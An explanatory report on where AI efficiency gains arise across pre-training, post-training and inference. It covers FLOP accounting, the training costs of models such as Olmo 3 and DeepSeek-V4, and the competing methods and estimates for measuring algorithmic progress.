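# Where efficiency gains occur in AI systems: training, post-training and inference

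## What training, post-training and inference each do and cost

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Developers build one in two steps. Pre-training, the first and usually the larger, trains the model on a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then turns the result into something people can use. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Developers have found ways to save computation in all three phases, and savings in any of them can lead to the same improvement in a product, such as a lower price or better answers. A claim such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" is therefore hard to judge without knowing which phase it concerns.

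A token is a small piece of text, either a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split a data set of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them.

### One model through its three phases

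The model Olmo 3 is a good example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published its data, code and timings. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The figures below are for the larger one.

At the start of pre-training, the parameters hold random values. The model processes a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Olmo 3 was trained this way on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two short stages followed, using the same procedure on more carefully selected data. One concentrated on mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents, so the model could handle texts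 of up to about 65,000 tokens. Ettinger and colleagues include both stages in their pre-training timings. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training in answering requests.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that pair a request with a good response. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the examples include a long chain of reasoning before the answer. The arithmetic is the same as in pre-training, and only the data differ. The team then used preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses so that it favours the better ones. The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts (against the known answer to a maths problem, for instance), and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Understanding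 Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the sequence of pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the standard pipeline.

The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pre-training took about 47 of those days and post-training nine. These figures exclude most of the experiments and failed runs that led to the recipe. Pre-training took an even larger share for another openly documented model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 235,000 of 250,000 chip-hours for pre-training and 4,000 for post-training.

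Reinforcement learning includes inference, because a model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the energy that each stage of Olmo 3 used. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, generating attempts took 87% of the energy of the post-training specific to that version. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that updated the parameters sat idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar imbalance at larger scale, with as many as 8,576 chips for inference and 1,920 for training during reinforcement learning.

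Inference starts when someone sends the finished model a request. The model processes the whole request in a single pass, then writes its answer one token at a time, with another pass through the parameters for each new token. The parameters don't change during inference.

### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. The two rules of thumb below use N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

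To process a token, a model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running total. With two operations per parameter, a forward pass through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP, and inference requires one such pass for each token the model reads or writes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because, as the technical report *CWM* (2025) explains, it involves two calculations at each layer, one for the parameters and one for the inputs. Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token.

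- Training: about 6ND FLOP in total
- Inference: about 2N FLOP per token

Kaplan and colleagues set out this accounting in 2020, and researchers still use it. It leaves out the computation for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues could ignore it because their texts ran to only 1,024 tokens, but at extreme lengths attention becomes the main computational bottleneck. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that handle a million tokens at once. These models also use only some of their parameters for any given token. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion, so N in the formulas is 49 billion. With its 33 trillion training tokens, the rule gives roughly 10²⁵ FLOP for pre-training.

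A model with rounder numbers will be the running example from here on. It has N = 100 billion parameters and D = 2 trillion training tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, describe as practitioners' rule of thumb. Then:

- Pre-training costs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Inference costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, or 200 billion operations, for every token served.

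By the same rule, Olmo 3's main pre-training stage took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as the example, but the model has a third of the parameters, so it needs a third as much compute per token to run. Its developers used their compute to train on more data instead of building a bigger model. This is called overtraining when a model is trained on more data than would minimise the training compute needed to reach the same performance.

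### A cost paid once and a cost paid on every use

Developers pre-train a model once, however many people use it, but every token processed during inference takes additional compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this "train once, deploy many". *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives a model's lifetime compute, in floating-point operations, as 6ND for training plus 2N for each token in requests and answers, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

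Serving uses as much compute as pre-training once the model has served 3D tokens. N cancels out, so this threshold is the same for large and small models trained on the same data. In the running example, it is 6 trillion tokens. Pre-training compute is a tenth of serving compute at 60 trillion tokens served, and a hundredth at 600 trillion.

Halving the compute used to pre-train the example model saves 6 × 10²³ FLOP once, while halving its inference compute saves 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The inference saving is trivial for a research prototype, but it overtakes the pre-training saving at the same threshold of 6 trillion tokens.

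Popular models pass such thresholds quickly. Google's APIs, the interfaces through which outside software calls its models, handle nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate they process 6 trillion tokens in a little over three hours, though the traffic is spread over many models. Google says that one model, Gemini 4 Neon, passed 100 trillion API tokens less than three weeks after its launch (EconoTimes, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*, 2026). Neon's threshold would be 99 trillion tokens if Google trained it on as much data as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, which is a guess made only to give a sense of scale. Volumes this large are recent. Google's total across all its products rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month to 3.2 quadrillion in two years, according to figures its chief executive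 gave in The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*.

The same number of FLOP can cost more in inference than in training, because chips run less efficiently when generating text. According to Sardana and colleagues, chips typically run at 40–60% of their peak arithmetic speed during training but can fall to about 1% during generation, when tokens are produced one at a time and the chip waits on memory. Reading a request is much more efficient, close to training levels. At 50% for training and 1% for generation, the model in the running example would use as much chip time for generation as for pre-training after 120 billion generated tokens, compared with 6 trillion when counting FLOP alone. The 1% is a low-end figure, and operators raise it by handling many requests at once, so the threshold for most services lies between the two.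 In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues found that generation took about eight times as long as the corresponding training step, although by the rules of thumb generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it.

### Better methods, better chips, bigger budgets

If a new method trains a model as capable as the running example with 6 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴, that is an algorithmic improvement. A new chip that performs the original 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations at half the price lowers the cost by the same amount, but the method still needs as many operations as before. A developer who spends twice as much will get a better model with no gain in efficiency. Newspaper comparisons of one year's models with the previous year's usually combine all three effects.

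Cleaner or better-chosen text also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so Epoch AI groups improvements in algorithms and data together as "software progress". Its estimates of the pace of this progress are for training, and it treats improvements in inference efficiency separately.

Some efficiency gains also depend on both the method and the chip. DeepSeek stores many of V4's parameters using four bits per number, which already saves memory. On present chips, operations that use these numbers have the same peak speed as eight-bit ones, but DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make them a third more efficient. That gain would come partly from the method and partly from the chip, and it would not show up in a count of FLOP because the number of operations would stay the same.

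### The phase of the method and the phase of the saving

Classifying an improvement by the phase it makes more efficient is often misleading, because developers may apply the method in a different phase.

Attention is the clearest case of an inference saving that comes from how a model is designed and trained. In three out of every four layers of Olmo 3, a token can look back over only the previous 4,096 tokens, a limit the team chose partly to keep inference affordable. DeepSeek went further and compressed the stored record of earlier text. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for that record. Users get cheaper inference, but DeepSeek pre-trained the model with this design, so the savings came with a new model rather than an update to the serving software.

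Inference methods can also make post-training more efficient. Simple systems for generating text in batches wait for the slowest answer before they start the next batch. Continuous batching, a technique for serving users, starts a new request as soon as any answer finishes. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) used it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning and describes it as critical for long attempts. Morrison and colleagues estimate that it prevented 54% waste for Olmo 3.

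More pre-training can also make post-training more efficient. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human chess games, then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models that had seen more games improved more with each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The researchers did not test whether this holds at the scale of commercial models.

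| Method | Phase where developers apply it | Phase where it saves compute |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, a faster-converging rule for updating parameters (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Pre-training | Pre-training |
| Compressed attention (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Pre-training | Inference |
| Overtraining a smaller model | Pre-training | Inference |
| Distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs | Post-training | Inference |
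| Preference tuning for brief answers (Olmo 3 Instruct) | Post-training | Inference |
| Training the model to tolerate four-bit numbers (*DeepSeek-V4*) | Post-training | Inference |
| Continuous batching | Inference | Inference and post-training |
| Sampling many answers and keeping the best | Inference | Pre-training |

Some of these methods save compute at one stage by using more at another. Overtraining and distillation use extra training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference, while sampling many answers lets a model trained with less compute match a better one by using more compute per question. Continuous batching wastes less of the capacity of an operator's existing chips, without requiring extra compute at another stage.

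How soon users benefit from an efficiency method depends on the phase in which developers apply it, even if the savings come in another phase. A change to pre-training reaches users only when developers build a new model from scratch. For Olmo 3, that took 47 days of pre-training and nine days of post-training once the recipe was settled. A change to post-training can reach users within weeks. For example, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. A change to the serving software requires no training, so operators can apply it to a model already in use as soon as they have tested it.

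## Choosing a measure of efficiency

According to three published estimates, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 8, 6 or 7.5 months. The last is equivalent to a threefold improvement a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares them and argues that their agreement means little, because two concern training and one concerns inference. Anyone making such an estimate has to decide what to hold fixed, which cost to count and how to score capability. Each decision can change the estimate severalfold.

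### Fixing capability or fixing the budget

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) counts the operations that later methods needed to match the accuracy the image classifier AlexNet reached in 2012. By 2019, the best method needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. This is a measure of catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. Another option is to measure frontier progress, the rise in capability over time at a fixed compute budget.

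In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two measures of efficiency with one formula, p = f(b), where p is performance, b is the compute budget and f represents the methods available at the time. With better methods, developers can reach the same performance with less compute, or higher performance with the same compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown call the first the access effect, because more developers can afford to reach that level of performance, and the second the performance effect.

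*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures efficiency gains in two ways, using the same collection of models. The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell about tenfold a year. Capability at a fixed compute budget rose by about 0.4 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 units apart. Both figures are medians of very scattered results (from 2-fold to 400-fold for the first), and the paper uses them only as a rough check on its main method.

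Catch-up progress can be fast even when frontier progress has stopped. Epoch AI points to distillation as an example. If the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, distilling it produces a model of similar ability with less compute, but doesn't show how to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

Catch-up figures also depend on how efficiently the first model was trained. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year, an absurd result that Ho and colleagues mention as a warning. Even without such outliers, the estimate depends heavily on how trends are averaged. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, fits a separate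 trend to each of several capability levels. The median trend is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

Catch-up progress also understates efficiency gains, because it can't be measured until some model has the capability and so leaves out the breakthrough that first made that capability feasible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. Catch-up progress is the right measure for estimating how soon developers with smaller budgets will have today's capabilities, but it is a poor guide to what the largest developers will build next.

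### Converting a better score into compute

Frontier progress comes in points on some test, and five points on one test may be worth more than five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore convert points into compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an improvement raises its score. Let C′ be the training compute that would have produced the higher score without the improvement. Then:

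- Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C
- Effective compute = efficiency gain since a reference date × physical compute

An example with invented scores shows the steps. A developer uses one recipe to train three models. The largest is the running example from the previous section.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²² | 40 |
| 1.2 × 10²³ | 50 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 60 |

The score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, so these results lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A new method lifts the largest model from 60 to 67 with no extra training compute. Gaining those 7 points by scaling up the old recipe would have taken 10^(7/10), or about 5, times as much compute, so C′ is 6 × 10²⁴. Dividing by 1.2 × 10²⁴ gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In general, the gain is 10^(Δ/k), where Δ is the improvement in points and k is the number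 of points per tenfold increase in compute. The developer has spent 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP but has 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute relative to the old recipe.

Hernandez and Brown used the same multiplication for the whole field. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and they estimated that better algorithms made each operation 25 times as effective, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. That figure depends on how much compute 2012's methods would have needed to reach 2018's capabilities with more data but no new ideas, and nobody trained those models. In the invented example, too, nobody ran the old recipe at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the answer assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last point. Davidson and colleagues often settled for a lower bound, which they could get whenever an improved model beat a larger ordinary one.

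Because the score is in an exponent, small errors in it become large errors in the gain. If the line rose 7 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, the same improvement would be equivalent to 10 times the compute, not 5. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the slope from three generations of Meta's Llama models. The slope from one generation gave a 4-fold improvement in efficiency a year, and the slope from another gave a 20-fold improvement.

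Noise in the test causes a similar problem. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses, the programs that run a model through a task step by step, and finds that a 45-task test detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. On the line above, a dozen points corresponds to a 16-fold difference in compute.

### Training compute, compute per task or price

Training FLOP is the natural measure of what it takes to create a model, but it leaves out the compute needed to use one. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family reached 77.1% accuracy with its reasoning mode on and 53.0% with it off. Both modes used the same parameters, so the 24-point gain required no additional training FLOP. But with reasoning on, the average answer grew from 1,943 tokens to 8,728, and inference FLOP per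 task grew in proportion, about 4.5-fold.

Training compute and the cost of running a model can move in opposite directions from one model to the next. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it was more expensive to run because it used many more tokens at about the same cost per token.

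The dollar cost of training reflects factors that a count of operations leaves out. Hernandez and Brown found that the FLOP needed to train an image classifier to a certain accuracy fell 10-fold in four years. Entrants in a public contest cut the dollar cost of reaching the same accuracy 184-fold in under a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, partly through cheaper chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip.

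The prices users pay also include a profit margin. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models went from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half their price within two quarters, after DeepSeek released a rival, R1. Competition explains a change that large far better than engineering does. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove such effects. It reports that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but attributes only about 3-fold to algorithms.

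Price per task is a better measure of efficiency than the price per token that providers quote, because the number of tokens used per task varies so much. In the pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, Anthropic's Claude Opus models had a high price per token but answered in about 700 tokens, so each call was cheap. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent had a low price per token but used more than 10,000 tokens. The amount of text in a token also varies. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on choosing the cheapest adequate model for each request, finds that one Qwen model splits the same prompts into twice as many tokens as OpenAI's GPT models do. It also finds that about three quarters of the output tokens OpenAI bills for GPT-5-nano are reasoning that the user never sees.

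The cost of a task depends on the harness and reasoning settings as well as the model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* shows that the harness alone can change the cost three- to fourfold for one model, although the difference is under 10% for some others. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a request to Claude Sonnet 5 that leaves the reasoning settings blank defaults to high effort and lets the model adjust how much it reasons, while other models have different defaults. Analysts can therefore compare prices per task only if they have recorded the harness and settings used for each.

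### Loss, one benchmark or an index

Prediction loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it did not see in training. It falls smoothly as training compute grows, which makes it convenient for fitting curves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 such measurements from 2012 to 2023 to arrive at the eight-month halving time.

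Their estimate covers pre-training only, and prediction loss would have been a poor measure of anything else. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it much more useful without making it better at predicting web pages. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one such method, InstructGPT, had a compute-equivalent gain of over 3,900 on instruction following but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Loss also depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. For that reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) took its estimates for better data and tokenizers from other papers instead of testing them.

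Benchmarks are closer to what users want, but the measured efficiency gain depends on the target score. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* cites image-classifier results in which the halving time differs by about a factor of ten depending on the accuracy chosen. Scores near 0% or 100% barely respond to extra compute, so the straight line in the worked example can only hold in the middle of the range. Developers can also train for a particular benchmark, which raises the score more than general ability. The formula converts this excess into compute like any other improvement.

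An index of many benchmarks makes this harder to do and lasts longer, since new tests can replace those that models have mastered. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability rather than compute as above, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

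The researchers also looked for signs of training to the test. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on benchmarks whose results they don't, though the difference could be due to chance. A real difference of this size would matter because, with the researchers' average slope, 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling training compute.

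An index still depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it weights them. The one behind the 16-fold and 60-fold estimates gives ten benchmarks equal weight. Several of these test skills, such as using software tools, that developers of older models hardly trained for, which probably makes recent progress look faster. A single number also hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than Ho and colleagues' index predicts and worse on one that involves images.

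### When the curves are not parallel

The worked example gave one multiplier because of an unstated assumption that the two methods' lines are parallel. Suppose instead that the new method's line is steeper, rising 14 points per tenfold increase in compute, and that the scores at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP are still 67 for the new method and 60 for the old. Scaling the old method up to 67 still takes 5 times the compute, but scaling the new method down to 60 cuts compute by a factor of only 10^(7/14), or about 3.2. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* warns that discussions often confuse these two comparisons.

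Gundlach and colleagues deal with this by replacing the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the example, f is 3.2 at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 5 at 6 × 10²⁴. Both figures are correct, but neither means much without the scale. In their experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower, more demanding one. The function can even be undefined, for example if the old method levelled off at a score of 65 and so could not reach 67 with any amount of compute.

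Steeper curves also make the rate of progress depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use a design that activates only some parameters for each token. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so its growth rate is zero. The design stays the same throughout the series, so the 63% comes entirely from larger budgets.

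### One improvement, five multipliers

Suppose a developer wants to match the running example's score of 60 more cheaply. It keeps the old recipe but halves both the model and the data, to 50 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, which takes a quarter of the compute. On the original line, this model scores 54. Post-training that teaches it to reason at length then raises its score to 60 and uses negligible compute. The old model wrote 1,000 tokens per task, and the new one writes 4,000. The price per million tokens falls from $10 to $1. Halving the model's size accounts for a factor of two, and newer chips and lower profit margins account for the remaining factor of five.

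| Measure | Old model | New model | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP for a given prediction loss | Old recipe | Same recipe | None (1×) |
| Training FLOP for a score of 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²³ | 4× |
| Inference FLOP per task | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 0.5× |
| Price per task | $0.01 | $0.004 | 2.5× |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10× |

Each task now takes twice as much arithmetic, but the customer pays less than half as much. Inference has become less efficient for this task, though someone who saw only the prices would conclude the opposite.

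## Measuring efficiency gains in pre-training

Researchers have measured efficiency gains in pre-training for longer than in any other phase, using three methods. Some fit a formula to records of past models, some track which model reaches a given capability with the least compute, and some train small models and change one part at a time. Their estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. They also disagree about whether the gains come from a steady flow of new methods, better training data, or a few old inventions that help more as training runs grow.

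### The main inventions

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks. A common kind, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, uses attention to look back at every earlier token directly instead of relying on a fixed-size memory. In training, it can also process all the tokens of a passage at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over older designs at 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI equates this with almost two years of progress at the usual rate.

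Developers then learned to divide compute better between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the existing 280-billion-parameter Gopher but on four times as much text. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts, Chinchilla outperformed the larger model.

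The gain from this change, known as Chinchilla rebalancing, grows with the compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues express Kaplan's rule as N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and C is training compute in FLOP. For the running example's 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, this gives 1.4 trillion parameters and only about 150 billion tokens, instead of 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens. By their formula for the loss, a well-balanced model would match this model's loss with about a nineteenth of the compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the gain is 3.7-fold, and at 10²⁰ there is hardly any. Developers may never have followed Kaplan's rule that closely, so the formula could overstate their actual gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of its time.

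A mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, replaces part of each layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This lets the model hold more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and estimated an efficiency gain of at most twofold. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on over 300 trained models, reports a gain of more than sevenfold for a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters.

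Better optimisers have brought smaller gains. An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors found in the backward pass into changes to the parameters. Adam has been the default for almost a decade. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for V4, is about 40% more efficient than Adam's current form at every scale tested so far, according to work cited in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026).

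### Fitting a formula to past models

The estimate behind "threefold a year" comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its starting point is the scaling law from the Chinchilla work, which predicts a model's loss from its size and its data. The team added the passage of time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

- L is the prediction loss.
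- E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A / N_eff^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D_eff^β is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.
- Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A model with N parameters in year Y performs like a reference-year model with N_eff parameters, and g_N is the yearly growth rate of that advantage. D_eff and g_D do the same for data.

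Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The annual growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency, g_N and g_D, therefore add up, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years. "Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted about 90 variants of the scaling law to 231 models and compared how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The preferred variant gives a halving time of 8.4 months, so the two rates sum to about 0.99 a year and efficiency grows 2.7-fold annually. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to annual growth of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

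The team estimates a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, which it calls a naive extrapolation. That is about three times what a halving time of 8.4 months would produce over the same period. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in those years. No pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near 22,000-fold, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a 2023 budget. The estimate therefore rests on a smooth trend rather than direct comparisons.

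The formula doesn't easily separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, because methods improved and budgets grew steadily over the same years. It also can't distinguish better data from better use of the same data. It assumes that methods improve efficiency equally at all scales. The team tried versions in which α and β change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well, so the historical data don't show whether the assumption is right.

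Another assumption is that every developer in a given year is equally good at training models. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers differ, and that they choose their budgets after seeing how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of the benefit of their methods to data and underestimates progress. If they instead use less data because their methods are good enough without it, the fit overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or as 93%, depending on whether developers with better methods used more data or less.

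Whitfill suspects that the published estimate of the rate of progress is too high. β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit to past models. The estimated rate has β in its denominator, so this difference could inflate it by a factor of nine. If the correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the experiments and the historical fit differ in many other ways. The original team attributes the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data.

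Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, drop the assumption that developers are alike. They relate the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, to training compute, release period and developer. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute and Microsoft 60 times as much. Progress shared by all developers still came to 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year. This makes a ninefold overstatement less likely, though it doesn't rule out the bias. The analysis assigns each developer a fixed level of efficiency, so it can't account for a developer whose methods and budget change together, and the scores include the effects of post-training.

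The same study found that efficiency mattered much less for the best models than for small ones. Training compute for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, and compute accounts for 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

### Following the cheapest models

A simpler approach doesn't require a formula for loss. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each score level, he keeps only the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, then draws a best-fit line through those points. The slope is the rate of progress at that level.

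The compute required to reach a score of 30 or 40 fell 17-fold a year (1.22 orders of magnitude), and the compute required to reach 35 fell 26-fold (1.41 orders of magnitude). The median across all score levels was 16-fold a year, which means required compute halved about every three months. The average, using weights that Scher chose by judgement, was 60-fold, which means it halved about every two months. For the following year, he expected a reduction of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

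These rates are so much faster partly because they include gains from post-training, such as teaching models to reason at length, but leave out the extra inference compute that reasoning takes. The trend lines are also based on few models. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows how unstable such lines can be. It estimates a halving time for image classifiers of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, 5.4 months at 84% and 0.67 months at 88%. Models reach the highest accuracy levels last, so the record there is short and one efficient new model can change the slope.

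The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses a capability index too, but separates the effect of compute before looking at time. Ho and colleagues assume that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the method and data. They first estimate k within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of one generation share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, which gives an average k of 0.168. With k fixed, they work out b for other models. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because the three Llama generations give such different values of k. If the researchers follow the models with the highest b instead of the highest capability,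 the central estimate rises to 9.

Estimating k within model families partly avoids Whitfill's objection, because the training recipe stays constant while compute varies. But using one k for every model still assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale.

### Changing one part at a time

Controlled experiments can test that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have. They replaced its parts one at a time with older or alternative versions and adjusted the learning rate (the size of each update to the parameters). They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

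| Modern choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling values before each block of a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of token positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05× |

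In these small runs, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, less than the 21.7-fold gain implied by multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from the LSTM to an early Transformer. The researchers compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the rest of the car wasn't built for it, so the test exaggerates the newer engine's contribution.

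They then included estimates from other papers of a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, threefold from better data and 1.6-fold from better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 76-fold. The statistical estimate of 22,000-fold is 290 times as large.

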